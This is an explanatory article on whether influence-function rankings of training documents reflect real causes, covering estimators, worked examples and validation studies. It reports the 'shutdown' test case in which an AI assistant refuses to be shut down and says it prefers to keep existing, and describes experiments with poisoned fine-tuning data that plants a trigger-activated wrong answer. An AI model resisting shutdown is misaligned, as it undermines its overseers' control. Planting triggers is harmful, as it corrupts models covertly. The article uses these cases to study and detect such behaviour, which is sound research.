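# Are a Model's Most Influential Training Documents Real Causes or Noise in the Estimate?

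## What an influence score claims about a training document

Training data attribution estimates how much each document in a model's training data contributed to a given output. Training a language model means gradually adjusting its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that the text of many millions of documents becomes more probable. In principle, a single document's contribution could be measured by removing it, training the model again and seeing how the probability of the output changes. That change is the document's leave-one-out effect. It answers a counterfactual question, meaning one about what the model would have output if the training data had been different in a specified way. Retraining a large model once per document is infeasible, so researchers use the finished model to estimate a score for each document and rank the documents by score.

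*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) presents such rankings for four language models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. In one test case, called "shutdown", a person tells an AI assistant that the experiment is over and asks whether it consents to being shut down. The assistant refuses and writes that it would prefer to continue existing and learning.

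The 20 highest-ranked documents for the 810-million-parameter model all shared short strings of words with this exchange, but hardly any were related to it in meaning. One was a history of the Anglican church in the American colonies, whose congregations had become used to "existing under their own authority". Another, on Israeli coalition politics, said that a government without a majority had no right to "continue existing". The top ten also included an article on arsenic in Bangladeshi groundwater and a page of comment spam about cannabis oil.

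The list for the 52-billion-parameter model was very different. The top document was a scene from a novel in which the ship's computer, Hal, asks the departing crew why they cannot stay, followed by a story about a man dying of thirst in a desert. Lower entries included a chatbot script about emotions and a story in which aliens decide whether humans may go on living. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), a plain-language summary of the work, names survival instinct and humanlike emotions in AIs as the themes. But the top ten also includes a car dealer's quarrel with a bankrupt customer over a truck, and a fable in which a circle lectures a triangle about dimensions.

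The first list could be right even though the second seems more believable. A small model may really have picked up the phrase "continue existing" from church history, and the Hal scene may look like a cause mainly because a human reader can see the connection. Neither list was checked against a retrained model, because retraining at this scale would have cost too much.

The set-up also limits what either list could show. The assistant that wrote the refusal was a fine-tuned model larger than any of the four, while the scores concern pretrained models, so the documents bear on why a pretrained model assigns that text a higher or lower probability. Grosse and colleagues scanned at least 10 million sequences of 512 tokens each (a token is a word or piece of a word), which is only a fraction of the training corpus, so the top-ranked documents are the highest-ranked among those scanned.

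### From a document's weight to a score

The query is the prompt together with the completion whose causes we want to find. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the probability of a whole completion is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. This product is tiny for a paragraph, so it is easier to add the natural logarithms of the probabilities. The sum is the completion's log-probability, measured in nats. An increase of 1 nat multiplies the probability by e, about 2.72.

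Now let one document count for slightly more in training. Suppose there are N documents, the loss L(z, θ) measures how badly weights θ predict document z, and training finds the weights with the lowest average loss. Give one document an extra weight ε and the best weights become a function of ε:

θ(ε) = the θ that minimises (1/N) Σ L(zᵢ, θ) + ε L(z, θ)

Setting ε to 1/N adds a second copy of the document, and setting it to −1/N removes the document. The influence function is the slope of this relation at ε = 0. To find it, note that the gradient of the total loss (its slope with respect to each weight) is zero at the minimum and must stay zero as ε changes. Differentiating that condition gives

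dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

where H is the Hessian, or curvature: the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. One more application of the chain rule turns a shift in the weights into a shift in the quantity of interest, f, which in Grosse and colleagues is the log-probability of the completion given the prompt. With a substitute for H that suits neural networks, the influence score is

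score(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The query's gradient, ∇f, shows how much the completion's log-probability would rise if each weight increased slightly. The document's gradient, ∇L, shows the same for the document's loss, and training on the document moves the weights in the direction of −∇L. The dot product of ∇f and −∇L is large and positive when a step that makes the document more probable also makes the completion more probable.

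The middle factor accounts for the rest of the training data by dividing by the curvature of the loss. Giving one document extra weight barely moves the model's parameters in directions of high curvature, because even a small move there sharply raises the loss on other documents. The same push moves them much further in directions of low curvature. As a result, the flattest directions can dominate a score, along with any error in the gradients there.

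The score uses G + λI instead of H because the derivation assumes that training reached a unique minimum, which is usually false for a large network. Many settings of the weights fit the data equally well, and developers stop training early. H may then have no inverse, or may have negative curvature in some directions. G, the Gauss–Newton Hessian, treats the network's outputs as linear in its weights near their final values and never has negative curvature. The damping term λ keeps the inverse finite. Grosse and colleagues set λ in each layer to a tenth of the average curvature, so a direction with no curvature counts about 11 times as much as an average one. With this substitution, the score approximates a different counterfactual from removing the document and retraining.

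Readers of a finished ranking should first check its sign convention. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) defines the score on the query's loss, so a positive value marks a document that hurts the prediction, whereas Grosse and colleagues define it on the log-probability, so a positive value marks one that helps. If the ranking is sorted under the wrong convention, the documents at the top are those that did most to make the output less likely.

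### The estimators in use

The gradient dot product is the simplest score. It leaves curvature out altogether and multiplies the query's gradient by the document's.

EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) keeps the curvature but simplifies it. For a model with 52 billion weights, the full curvature matrix would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. EK-FAC treats each layer as independent of the others and builds each layer's block of the matrix from two much smaller matrices, one for the signals entering the layer and one for the gradients at its output. It then refits the size of the curvature in each resulting direction.

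TracIn, a method from 2020, multiplies the gradient dot product at each of several training checkpoints by the learning rate at that point, then adds up the results. Its score therefore depends on earlier stages of training as well as the end.

*Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) describes TRAK as using a set of models trained on random subsets of the data. According to Zhu and Cangelosi, TRAK draws on neural tangent kernel theory, which approximates a network by a model that is linear in its weights.

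TrackStar (2024) is designed for pretraining corpora. It compresses the gradients, corrects them using approximate curvature, and rescales each to the same length so that a document cannot rank higher just because its gradient is large.

The choice between these methods can completely change which documents rank highest. Grosse and colleagues ran the gradient dot product and EK-FAC on the same 100,000 sequences with the 810-million-parameter model. For the shutdown query, EK-FAC's top document was a talk about the Spartans at Thermopylae that contains "as long as possible", a phrase from the assistant's answer. The gradient dot product's top document was the transcript of a paper-craft tutorial. For a query about how economists measure inflation, 36 of EK-FAC's top 50 documents contained "inflation", "measure" or "consumer price index", compared with 10 of the gradient dot product's top 50.

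Shared keywords are weak evidence of causation, but Grosse and colleagues also made a numerical comparison. They solved a modified training problem close to the final weights and used its solutions as reference values. EK-FAC agreed with these values better than the gradient dot product did, both on small regression and image tasks and on the language model. So a craft tutorial may top a gradient-dot-product list because that method ignores curvature. Checking this by running a better estimator over the same documents takes little compute.

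### Four numbers worked by hand

A small example shows how far off a score can be even when the model is simple. The model is a single number θ, trained on the four numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10. The loss on each is half the squared error, ½(z − θ)², which is also, up to a constant, the negative log-probability under a bell curve of unit width centred on θ. The best θ is the mean, 4. If the query is the number 5, its loss is ½(5 − 4)² = 0.5.

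If we remove the 10 and retrain, the mean drops to 2 and the query's loss rises by 4.0, to ½(5 − 2)² = 4.5. This increase is the true leave-one-out effect.

The influence function gets there without retraining. The curvature of the average loss is 1. The gradient of the loss on the 10 is 4 − 10 = −6, so θ moves at a rate of +6 per unit of extra weight on it. Removal means a weight of −¼, which predicts a move of −1.5, to 2.5. The gradient of the query's loss is 4 − 5 = −1, and multiplying it by −1.5 gives a predicted rise of 1.5. The same calculation for each of the four numbers gives this table:

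| Number removed | Mean, predicted | Mean, actual | Change in query loss, predicted | Change in query loss, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.75 | 5.00 | −0.75 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 4.50 | 4.67 | −0.50 | −0.44 |
| 3 | 4.25 | 4.33 | −0.25 | −0.28 |
| 10 | 2.50 | 2.00 | +1.50 | +4.00 |

All four scores have the right sign and are in the right order, but their sizes are wrong, and the top-ranked score has the worst error. This problem is convex, and training reaches its single minimum exactly, so these errors don't come from the difficulties that neural networks add.

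Two approximations cause the error. First, the formula holds curvature fixed, but removing the 10 also removes its share of the curvature, which falls from 1 to ¾. Dividing the predicted move of −1.5 by ¾ gives the exact move, −2. Second, the formula treats the query's loss as a straight line. Even if the mean had stopped at 2.5, the loss would have risen by 2.625, not the predicted 1.5.

The curvature error shrinks as the dataset grows. Removing one number from a set of N changes the mean by N/(N − 1) times the predicted amount, which is a third more than predicted when N is four and almost exactly as predicted when N is a million. The error becomes large again when a large share of the data is removed at once.

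Because the formula is linear, it also predicts that adding a copy of a document and removing the document have equal and opposite effects. It predicts that a second copy of the 10 would lower the query's loss by 1.5. But the loss starts at only 0.5 and cannot go below zero, and the actual drop is 0.48.

Which number ranked first matters for the shutdown lists too. The 10 is the least similar of the four to the query, but it ranks first because it keeps the mean up near 5. The 3 is the most similar, yet the model's prediction for the query improves without it. The reason is easy to see in a model this small, but in a language model the same situation would look like an irrelevant document at the top of the ranking.

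### How large real scores are

Grosse and colleagues interpret a score of 1 to mean that adding a second copy of the document would raise the log-probability of the whole completion by 1 nat, which multiplies its probability by e. On the 52-billion-parameter model, scores above 0.1 were rare, and none of the eight queries they plotted had a document above 1. A score of 0.1 corresponds to a probability increase of about 10.5 percent. For a query about a binary search program, the two documents they show from near the top of the list scored 0.018 and 0.016, which correspond to increases of less than 2 percent each.

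Scores tended to be higher on smaller models, but the documents did not look more plausible. For an arithmetic word problem about a girl selling clips to her friends, the document shown for the 52-billion-parameter model is a trigonometry lesson that scores 0.083. The one shown for the 810-million-parameter model is a sequence that repeats the tokens "rlca" and "add", and it scores 1.089. Taken literally, the second score means that one more copy of that sequence would have nearly tripled the probability of a correct solution. That is possible in principle, but a high score clearly does not rule out an implausible document, and what counts as a large score differs between model sizes.

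The scores also have a heavy tail. Grosse and colleagues fitted several curves to the top 500 scores from a scan of 5 million sequences and found that a power law, in which the number of documents above a given score falls as a fixed power of that score, fit most queries best. A goodness-of-fit test rejected the power law for two of the eight queries, and a third was right at the threshold. For the shutdown query the fitted exponent was 2.28, low enough that the distribution's standard deviation is infinite. Wider searches therefore keep finding extreme scores, and the top document in a partial scan may not be the top document overall. Grosse and colleagues thought they had probably missed documents more influential than the ones they printed.

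On the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1 percent of sequences accounted for between 12 and 52 percent of the total positive influence, depending on the query. Grosse and colleagues call this a very crude measure because summing only the positive scores can count noise as influence. Many documents may push the completion's probability up or down more or less at random, and these effects would largely cancel if the negative scores were included. The researchers suspected that influence was more concentrated than their figures showed, but knew of no good way to correct for the noise.

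In a scan of 10 million sequences, the top 1 percent is 100,000 documents. Even if they carry 52 percent of the positive influence, the upper figure, each accounts on average for only about five millionths of the total. The highest scores are well above that average but still small compared with the information content of the completion, which Grosse and colleagues put at much more than 1 nat. They concluded that the model had learned these completions from many documents together. Anthropic likewise described the influence as diffuse, although a small fraction of the data accounts for most of it.

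These findings are from 2023, on pretrained models far smaller than the largest of the time. If they hold more widely, a top-ranked document is usually one small contributor among many, even when its score is accurate. In another query, an assistant turns down a proposed bargain between its "helpfulness" and "harmlessness" modules. On the 52-billion-parameter model, a passage about designing safe objectives for AI agents scores 0.126 for this query. If that score were exactly right, deleting the passage and retraining would cut the refusal's probability to about 88 percent of its original value.

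## Deciding what "causal" means before testing it

"Cause" can mean several things here, and a ranking of training documents can be right about one and wrong about another. If someone deleted the passage about safe objectives, retrained the 52-billion-parameter model and found the refusal just as probable, the passage's score of 0.126 might still be accurate, because the formula behind it does not describe a deletion followed by a full training run.

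The most familiar meaning of "causal" is the leave-one-out effect, which is how much the output would change if the model were trained without a single document. Removing a group of documents is a different test, because documents that can substitute for each other may have a large effect together and hardly any alone. Adding a second copy of a document shows whether more of the same text would strengthen the output. A test can also leave most of training unchanged and change how a document is used only near the end, for instance by taking one extra training step on it.

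Each of these comes in two versions, because a training run depends on chance choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the documents, which are fixed by a seed. An experiment that keeps the same seed measures a document's effect on one particular run, while an average over many seeds measures its effect on what the training procedure tends to produce. The two results can differ for a single document, because its effect may be smaller than the variation between seeds.

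The model trained on 1, 2, 3 and 10 shows how much two of these meanings can differ. If the query is 4.5 instead of 5, removing the 10 lowers the mean from 4 to 2 and raises the query's loss by 3.0, so the 10 seems to support the prediction. But adding a second 10 moves the mean past the query to 5.2, which also raises the loss by 0.12. The influence function predicts a rise of 0.75 for the removal and an equal fall for the extra copy.

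### Why the scores miss the leave-one-out effect

Influence functions predict leave-one-out effects well in convex models such as logistic regression. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested how accurate they are in neural networks. Their first network, trained on measurements of iris flowers, was small enough that they could calculate the curvature exactly. With weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.97 (1 means the same order, 0 means no relation). Without weight decay it was 0.51. Widening the network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56.

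Rank correlations were lower for larger image classifiers. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the correlation for the hardest test image was 0.87 in a network with 2,600 parameters and 0.22 in ResNet-50, a much deeper network. Correlations also varied by query, ranging from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images in the small network, so a method that works for one query may fail for another on the same model.

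On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, the correlations were below 0.15, partly because of how the effects were measured. Basu and colleagues removed an image and continued training from the finished weights for two epochs (passes through the data), rather than retraining from scratch. Two extra epochs with no image removed lowered the loss on one of the two test images by 0.679. A change that large can easily hide the effect of removing one image. They suggested measuring the effects of removing groups of images instead.

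Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the distance between an influence estimate and leave-one-out retraining into five terms:

1. The warm-start gap arises because retraining begins from the original random weights, while the formula describes a move away from the finished ones. A neural network has many minima, and the two starting points can lead to different ones.
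2. The proximity gap comes from the damping term λ, which acts as a penalty on leaving the finished weights. Ordinary retraining has no such penalty.
3. The non-convergence gap appears when developers stop training before the loss reaches its minimum. Further training then changes the model even if all the documents stay in.
4. Linearisation error is the cost of replacing a curved response with a straight line.
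5. Solver error is the cost of inverting the curvature matrix only approximately.

To measure the terms, they removed 20 randomly chosen training examples, one at a time, from each of several models and recorded how far the model's outputs moved at each stage. The table gives some of their results. The figures are distances between outputs and are comparable only within a row.

| Model and data | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearisation | Solver |
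|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, cancer diagnosis | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Two-layer perceptron, FashionMNIST | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Two-layer transformer, Penn Treebank text | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

The warm-start, proximity and non-convergence gaps dominate in every neural network. Even a perfect calculation would leave them in place, because they come from asking a different question. In the transformer, the only language model tested, linearisation and solver error together make up about 5 percent of the total. The transformer is tiny by current standards, but its largest term, the non-convergence gap, may also matter for large language models, because their developers also stop training early.

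The four-number model illustrates that gap. Suppose training had stopped at 3, on its way up to 4. Continuing without the 10 takes the model down to 2, while continuing with all four numbers would have taken it up to 4, so removing the 10 made a difference of −2. Comparing the new model with the old one gives only −1, half of that effect.

As a correction, Bae and colleagues continued training twice from the finished weights, once with every example and once without the example in question, and used the difference between the two runs. The correlation with influence estimates rose from 0.05 to 0.69 on FashionMNIST and from 0.21 to 0.73 on MNIST. Anyone who tests a document by continued training needs the run with every example as a control.

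The two groups disagree on some points. Basu and colleagues found that retraining from scratch and from the finished weights gave similar results, whereas Bae and colleagues found that the warm-start gap is often the largest term. Bae and colleagues also saw no strong effect of depth. They point out that earlier tests used strong weight decay or trained to convergence, which shrinks the warm-start and non-convergence gaps and may partly explain the disagreement. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) re-examined the earlier experiments and still described the reason for the fragility as unclear.

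### The question the formula does answer

If the estimates miss the leave-one-out effect mainly because they answer another question, it should be possible to write that question down. Bae and colleagues call it the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. Take the finished model and give one document more or less weight. Then let the weights adjust, with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on the training data and another for moving the weights. In the notation used so far, with θˢ for the weights at which training stopped,

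PBRF(ε) = the θ that minimises (1/N) Σ Dᵢ(θ, θˢ) + ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θˢ‖²

As before, ε = −1/N removes the document. (Bae and colleagues write the middle term with the opposite sign.) Dᵢ is the Bregman divergence for document i:

Dᵢ(θ, θˢ) = ℓᵢ(y) − ℓᵢ(yˢ) − ∇ℓᵢ(yˢ)ᵀ(y − yˢ)

Here y and yˢ are the model's outputs on document i at θ and at θˢ, and ℓᵢ is the loss as a function of those outputs. With the usual loss for language models, including the divergence amounts to training the new model to reproduce the old model's predicted probabilities instead of the actual next tokens. The divergence is never negative and is zero when the outputs have not changed, so at ε = 0 the best weights are θˢ itself, even if training stopped early. This removes the effect of extra training.

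Replacing the outputs and the loss with their local approximations gives the solution θˢ − ε(G + λI)⁻¹∇L(z, θˢ), which shifts the weights by the same amount as the influence score assumes. The score therefore differs from the PBRF only through linearisation and solver error. This reading is still in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, introduces the PBRF as a remedy for the original formula's poor performance, and *Steering by Influence* (2026) uses the PBRF in its appendix to justify the damped Gauss–Newton form.

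Influence estimates agreed well with the PBRF in the cases that Bae and colleagues measured. For a multilayer perceptron on MNIST, estimates of the change in test loss correlated at 0.98 with the PBRF and −0.55 with retraining from scratch. For ResNet-20, the figures were 0.81 and 0.09. Correlations based on 20 removals are rough, and the −0.55 is not evidence of a true reversal, since the rank correlation for the same network was 0.01. Still, the contrast appears in all five image classifiers and in two regression tasks.

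Grosse and colleagues checked EK-FAC against the PBRF, so their comparison doesn't test the warm-start, proximity and non-convergence gaps. A score could match the PBRF perfectly and still be wrong about whether deleting the document and training a new model would make the shutdown refusal more or less likely.

### A harsher verdict on language models

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (later published in Findings of EMNLP 2025) that influence functions mostly do not work on these models. They fine-tuned chat versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, each with about 7 billion parameters, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. They compared three gradient-based scores with RepSim, which ranks training examples by how similar the model's internal representations of them are to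 its representation of the query. The gradient-based scores were DataInf and LiSSA, which approximate the curvature, and the gradient dot product.

In one task, the fine-tuning data mixed 20 harmful examples with varying numbers of harmless ones, and the queries were harmful answers from the resulting model. When half the examples were harmful, all three gradient-based scores picked out a harmful one more than 80 percent of the time. With 20 harmful and 230 harmless examples, their accuracy on Llama 2 fell to between 0.1 and 7.3 percent, compared with 97.7 percent for RepSim. For an answer about insider trading, RepSim's top example was about identity theft, while DataInf's was a request for ways to recycle paper and the top example for the other two gradient-based scores was an explanation of linear regression.

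The second task asked each method to match a query with training examples of the same class. On sentences labelled with one of five emotions, RepSim reached 88.5 percent with Llama 2. The gradient-based scores reached only 27 to 33 percent, not far above the 20 percent expected from guessing among equal-sized classes. On arithmetic problems, every method reached at least 94 percent on both models. The third task was to find poisoned examples containing the same trigger phrase as the query. The gradient-based scores reached 72 to 82 percent with one trigger but only 16 to 43 percent with five.

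Li and colleagues give three causes for these failures, one of which is approximation error. They argue that the curvature of a fine-tuned model has low rank, so adding the damping term makes the inverse nearly a multiple of the identity matrix. The score then reduces to a gradient dot product, which would explain why LiSSA's results are almost the same as those of the score without curvature. But the argument holds only if λ is large compared with the curvature, so it does not apply to the EK-FAC scores of Grosse and colleagues, who set λ well below the average curvature.

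They also blame uncertain convergence. The accuracy of the gradient-based scores rose and fell during fine-tuning, so the result depended on which checkpoint the experimenter chose.

The cause they consider most fundamental is that parameters can change without a corresponding change in behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on harmless examples moved its weights by a distance of 0.13 and left its rate of compliance with harmful prompts almost unchanged. Fine-tuning on harmful examples moved the weights just as far but raised the rate by about 91 percentage points. This comparison considers only how far the weights moved. An influence score also depends on the direction, because it multiplies the shift by the query's gradient, so two shifts of equal length can have very different scores. The objection is stronger against the step from log-probability to behaviour, since a small change in one completion's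 log-probability may be a poor guide to whether the model complies with harmful requests in general.

The standard of success is also a problem. Li and colleagues assumed that the most influential examples were of the same kind as the query, and counted anything else as an error. That is reasonable for the harmful data, because they showed that fine-tuning on harmless examples alone did not produce the behaviour. It is more doubtful for emotion labels, where an example of sadness could help the model recognise anger by showing how the two differ. They did fine-tune new models on the examples that each method selected, and RepSim's selections gave better models on the emotion and grammar tasks. But this experiment shows which examples are good enough to train on, not which ones the original model depended on.

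Influence scores can match one target poorly without being random. Random scores would not have a correlation of 0.98 with the PBRF. Bae and colleagues also found that influence scores can help find labelling errors, which random scores would not. The researchers put random labels on a tenth of their MNIST training images and ranked the images by each one's estimated effect on its own loss. Checking the top 20 percent by PBRF found more than 80 percent of the wrong labels, whereas checking 20 percent at random would have found about 20 percent. Influence functions gave results close to the PBRF's. However, an image's effect on its own loss is much easier to detect than its effect on another query, and agreement with the PBRF is useful only to someone who wants to know what the PBRF measures.

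### How far rankings change with the question

In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), three of whom co-wrote the 2024 paper, diagnose the problem differently. They define influence by three choices: the behaviour to be explained, the intervention on the training example, and the training process that turns the intervention into a new model. They use "specification mismatch" for cases where two methods make different choices, and "approximation error" for cases where the methods make the same choices but calculate the answer with different accuracy.

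To separate the two, they used logistic regression on FashionMNIST, where they could compute each counterfactual almost exactly. They then repeated the comparisons with a small neural network on CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs. In both cases, they changed one choice at a time and compared the resulting rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

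| Choice varied | Rankings compared | τ, FashionMNIST | τ, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Query loss and lead over the strongest rival class | 0.747 | 0.944 |
| Behaviour | Query loss and raw score of the query's class | 0.408 | 0.501 |
| Intervention | Removal and extra weight of 0.001 | 0.914 | −0.052 |
| Intervention | Removal and extra weight of 0.1 | 0.771 | 0.060 |
| Training process | One gradient step and five steps | 0.957 | 0.970 |
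| Training process | One gradient step and the influence-function response | 0.043 | 0.058 |

The last row is relevant to the earlier disagreement between the gradient dot product and EK-FAC. A gradient dot product estimates the effect of one more training step on a document, while an influence function estimates the effect after the weights have settled again. These rankings are almost unrelated even when neither contains much error, so the paper-craft tutorial could be a fair answer to the question about one extra step. The two FashionMNIST rankings agreed more at the top than overall, sharing about 38 percent of their top 5 percent, compared with the 5 percent expected by chance.

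For the neural network, the low agreement between removal and extra weight calls for caution, because "removal" there meant re-optimising locally from the trained network, not training a new one. The two interventions also agreed on the sign of an image's influence in only 5 and 11 percent of cases, far less often than chance. The non-convergence gap may explain this. If both procedures simply continued training an unfinished network, they would tend to move the query's loss in the same direction whatever happened to the image, and so imply opposite signs for its influence.

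The choice of behaviour also mattered in a language model. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 science questions, 500 of which taught it to give a wrong answer when a trigger appeared in a particular context. They searched for those 500 with TracIn. Average precision was 0.481 when they scored examples using the loss on the whole response and 0.872 when they used only the answer token, compared with 0.105 for random selection. Deleting the top tenth of the answer-token ranking and retraining cut the rate of triggered wrong answers from 80.9 to 5.3 percent, almost as low as the 5.0 percent they got by deleting the 500 poisoned questions. This is much better evidence of causation than a resemblance between document and query.

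RepSim fared worse in this experiment than in 2024. Its average precision was 0.492, and it selected harmless examples containing the trigger about twice as often as random choice did. Those examples look like the poison but teach the correct answer. RepSim's earlier success may have come partly from tasks in which the examples that looked like the query were also the ones the researchers counted as its causes.

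### Matching the counterfactual to the purpose

Before running any test, it helps to write down the behaviour, the change to the data, where training restarts, and whether the answer should hold for one seed or many. The right choices depend on how the ranking will be used.

For debugging, the natural counterfactual is the repair the developer intends to make. That usually means removing a group of suspect documents, since one document rarely matters enough. If the repaired model will come from a fresh training run, the test should also use fresh runs, with several seeds. If the developer plans to patch the existing model with further training, it is better to test by continuing training from its current weights, as long as a second run with all the data serves as the control. The test should measure the fault itself, as with the answer token in the Qwen experiment.

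Assigning credit for data requires removing a document and retraining from scratch, with results averaged over seeds, because a contributor's share should not depend on the order of documents in training. Leave-one-out effects alone can be unfair, since two identical documents may each get almost no credit when the model can learn the same thing from either one. Data Shapley values address this by averaging a document's effect over many possible subsets of the data, but they require far more retraining. A PBRF-based score is a weak basis for payment unless someone has shown that it tracks the effect of removal in the model concerned.

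The random seed should stay fixed when explaining why one particular model refused to be shut down, because a different seed produces a different model. Explaining why models trained on this corpus tend to refuse requires averaging over seeds instead. In both cases, saying that certain stories caused the refusal is a claim about what would happen if the model were trained without them. The influence score supports only the narrower claim that giving those stories slightly less weight, while holding the model's other predictions nearly in place, would make this model slightly less likely to refuse.

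## Screening the top-ranked documents for artefacts of the score

Some documents would rank high for almost any query, which may be because their gradients are unusually large or their text is unusually short. In other cases, nearly all of a document's influence falls on one or two tokens, or the search covered so many documents that a few were bound to score high by chance. Anyone who can compute influence scores can check for these signs of an artefact without retraining the model.

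### Documents with large gradients

For every query, a document's influence score is proportional to the length of its gradient. The gradient is long when the model predicts the text badly, as it does with mislabelled examples or garbled pages.

A model with two weights and equal curvature in both directions shows the effect. Suppose training on document A pushes the weights by (3, 9) and training on document B pushes them by (2, 0.5). One query's log-probability depends only on the first weight, with gradient (1, 0), so A scores 3 and B scores 2. Another query's depends only on the second weight, with gradient (0, 1), so A scores 9 and B scores 0.5. A ranks first for both queries, even though most of its push is on the second weight, which doesn't affect the first query, and nearly all of B's push is on the weight that does.

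Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, proposed dividing each score by the document's effect on the model as a whole. They call the result relative influence and give two versions:

θ-relative influence = score(z) / ‖H⁻¹∇L(z, θ)‖

ℓ-relative influence = score(z) / √(influence of z on itself)

The θ version divides the score by how far the weights would move, and the ℓ version divides it by roughly how much the model's predictions would change overall. Both solve the problem of finding the training example that can change the query's loss the most when the model may change only by a fixed amount. The estimated effect grows in proportion to the weight placed on an example, so the best choice always changes the model by the full amount allowed. An example that changes the model a lot reaches that limit with very little weight.

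In the two-weight model, θ-relative influence is the cosine of the angle between the document's push and the query's gradient. For the first query, A falls to 0.32 and B scores 0.97. For the second, A still ranks first, with 0.95 to B's 0.24.

Barshan and colleagues compared the plain and relative scores for a logistic regression on MNIST and a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, using 10,000 test images for each. They took the top-ranked training image for each test image, counted how many different images appeared, and recorded the average probability the model gave to the correct labels of those images.

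| Classifier and measure | Plain score | θ-relative influence |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, different images ranked first | 2,704 | 8,582 |
| MNIST, average probability | 0.168 | 0.929 |
| CIFAR-10, different images ranked first | 2,279 | 8,264 |
| CIFAR-10, average probability | 0.431 | 0.918 |

With the plain score, each training image that reached the top of the MNIST lists did so for 3.7 test images on average, and the model usually misclassified it. A third model, which predicts the language of a surname, provides a text example. For the Russian name Vasyukov, the plain score's top examples were Tokovoi, Nasikan and Bakai, all Russian names that the model had misclassified as Japanese. Relative influence returned Gasyukov, Tsayukov and other names ending in "kov".

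The second list is easier to understand, but a relative score no longer estimates the effect, in nats, of adding one more copy of the document. It can rank a document first that the model already predicts well, even though removing that document would change very little. Scoring a whole corpus this way also takes a lot of compute, because it requires applying the curvature to every document's gradient as well as the query's. For screening, it is enough to compute the relative score for the top few hundred documents and see which ones drop.

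Influence functions also estimate the effect of tokens with large gradients poorly and may overstate it. Liu and Yang (2024) found this in *Tracing Privacy Leakage of Language Models to Training Data via Adjusted Influence Functions*, when they tried to trace private details in a model's output back to the training text. Their adjusted influence function gives these tokens less weight.

The researchers tested the adjusted influence function on several GPT-2 and Qwen-1.5 models with two datasets. In PII-E, the output repeats text from the training data, while in PII-CR the model must reason to an answer that is worded differently. Compared with the best existing influence functions, the adjusted version improved tracing accuracy by 21 to 74 percentage points on PII-E and by 3 to 46 on PII-CR. The researchers built both datasets so that the correct source of each output would be easy to identify.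 The gains therefore show that the method is better at finding the text they counted as the source, which may not be the text whose removal would change the output most.

A score can also be too low. In the four-number model, the 10 had the largest gradient, but its score understated the effect of removing it.

The simplest way to check whether a document ranks high regardless of the query is to add unrelated queries to the scan and count how many top lists it appears on. This adds little computation, because most of the work is in computing the documents' gradients, which can be reused for every query. Grosse and colleagues compressed their query gradients with negligible error and could hold hundreds of them in memory.

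Documents rarely appear on more than one list by chance. Two random lists of 100 documents out of 10 million share a document in about one of every 1,000 pairs. Twenty queries make 190 pairs, so chance would produce about 0.2 shared documents in total. A document on five of the twenty lists is therefore not there by chance, but it may be a real influence if the queries are alike. If all twenty are conversations with an assistant, a chatbot script could help with every one, so the extra queries should differ in format as well as subject.

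### Short texts and shared formats

Scaling every gradient to length 1, as TrackStar does, removes the problem of large gradients. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) did the same in *Under the Influence* for all the methods they tested on GPT-2-type models. The score then depends only on the gradient's direction, which can give short texts an advantage.

To see why, suppose each token contributes a gradient of length 1 and the gradients within a document are all at right angles to each other. One token helps the query, with a cosine of 0.5, and the others have no effect on it. A document of T tokens then has a gradient of length √T, so its cosine with the query is 0.5/√T. That is 0.25 for a text of 4 tokens and 0.025 for one of 400. Both texts contain the same one helpful token and scored 0.5 before scaling, but the short one scores ten times as high afterwards.

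Real documents will show a weaker effect, because the tokens of a coherent text often push the weights in similar directions. A top list full of fragments, headings and single sentences is a sign of the problem when most of the corpus is longer texts. A reasonable remedy is to rank each document against others of similar length, and to check whether the fragments still rank high without scaling. Cutting the corpus into sequences of equal length, such as the 512-token sequences used by Grosse and colleagues, avoids most of the problem.

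Scaling may not remove the effect of length, and it does not remove the effect of format. LESS, a method for choosing fine-tuning data, compares gradients by cosine so that long answers do not dominate. But *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Dai and colleagues that influence in LESS still tracks answer length. It also cites He and colleagues, who looked for training examples whose gradients matched those of harmful data and got lists, bullet points and maths questions.

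To separate format from content, Kim and colleagues wrote the answers to five question-answering benchmarks in seven formats, including true or false, a letter from A to D, and JSON. They then measured how closely the gradients of the resulting 35 datasets aligned, correcting for the noise within each dataset. The cosine similarity was near 0.4 between different benchmarks with the same type of answer, but near 0 when the questions were the same and the type of answer differed.

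The same pattern appeared in the examples LESS selected in earlier work. For MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, examples with letter answers were 3.7 times as common in the selected data as in the full pool.

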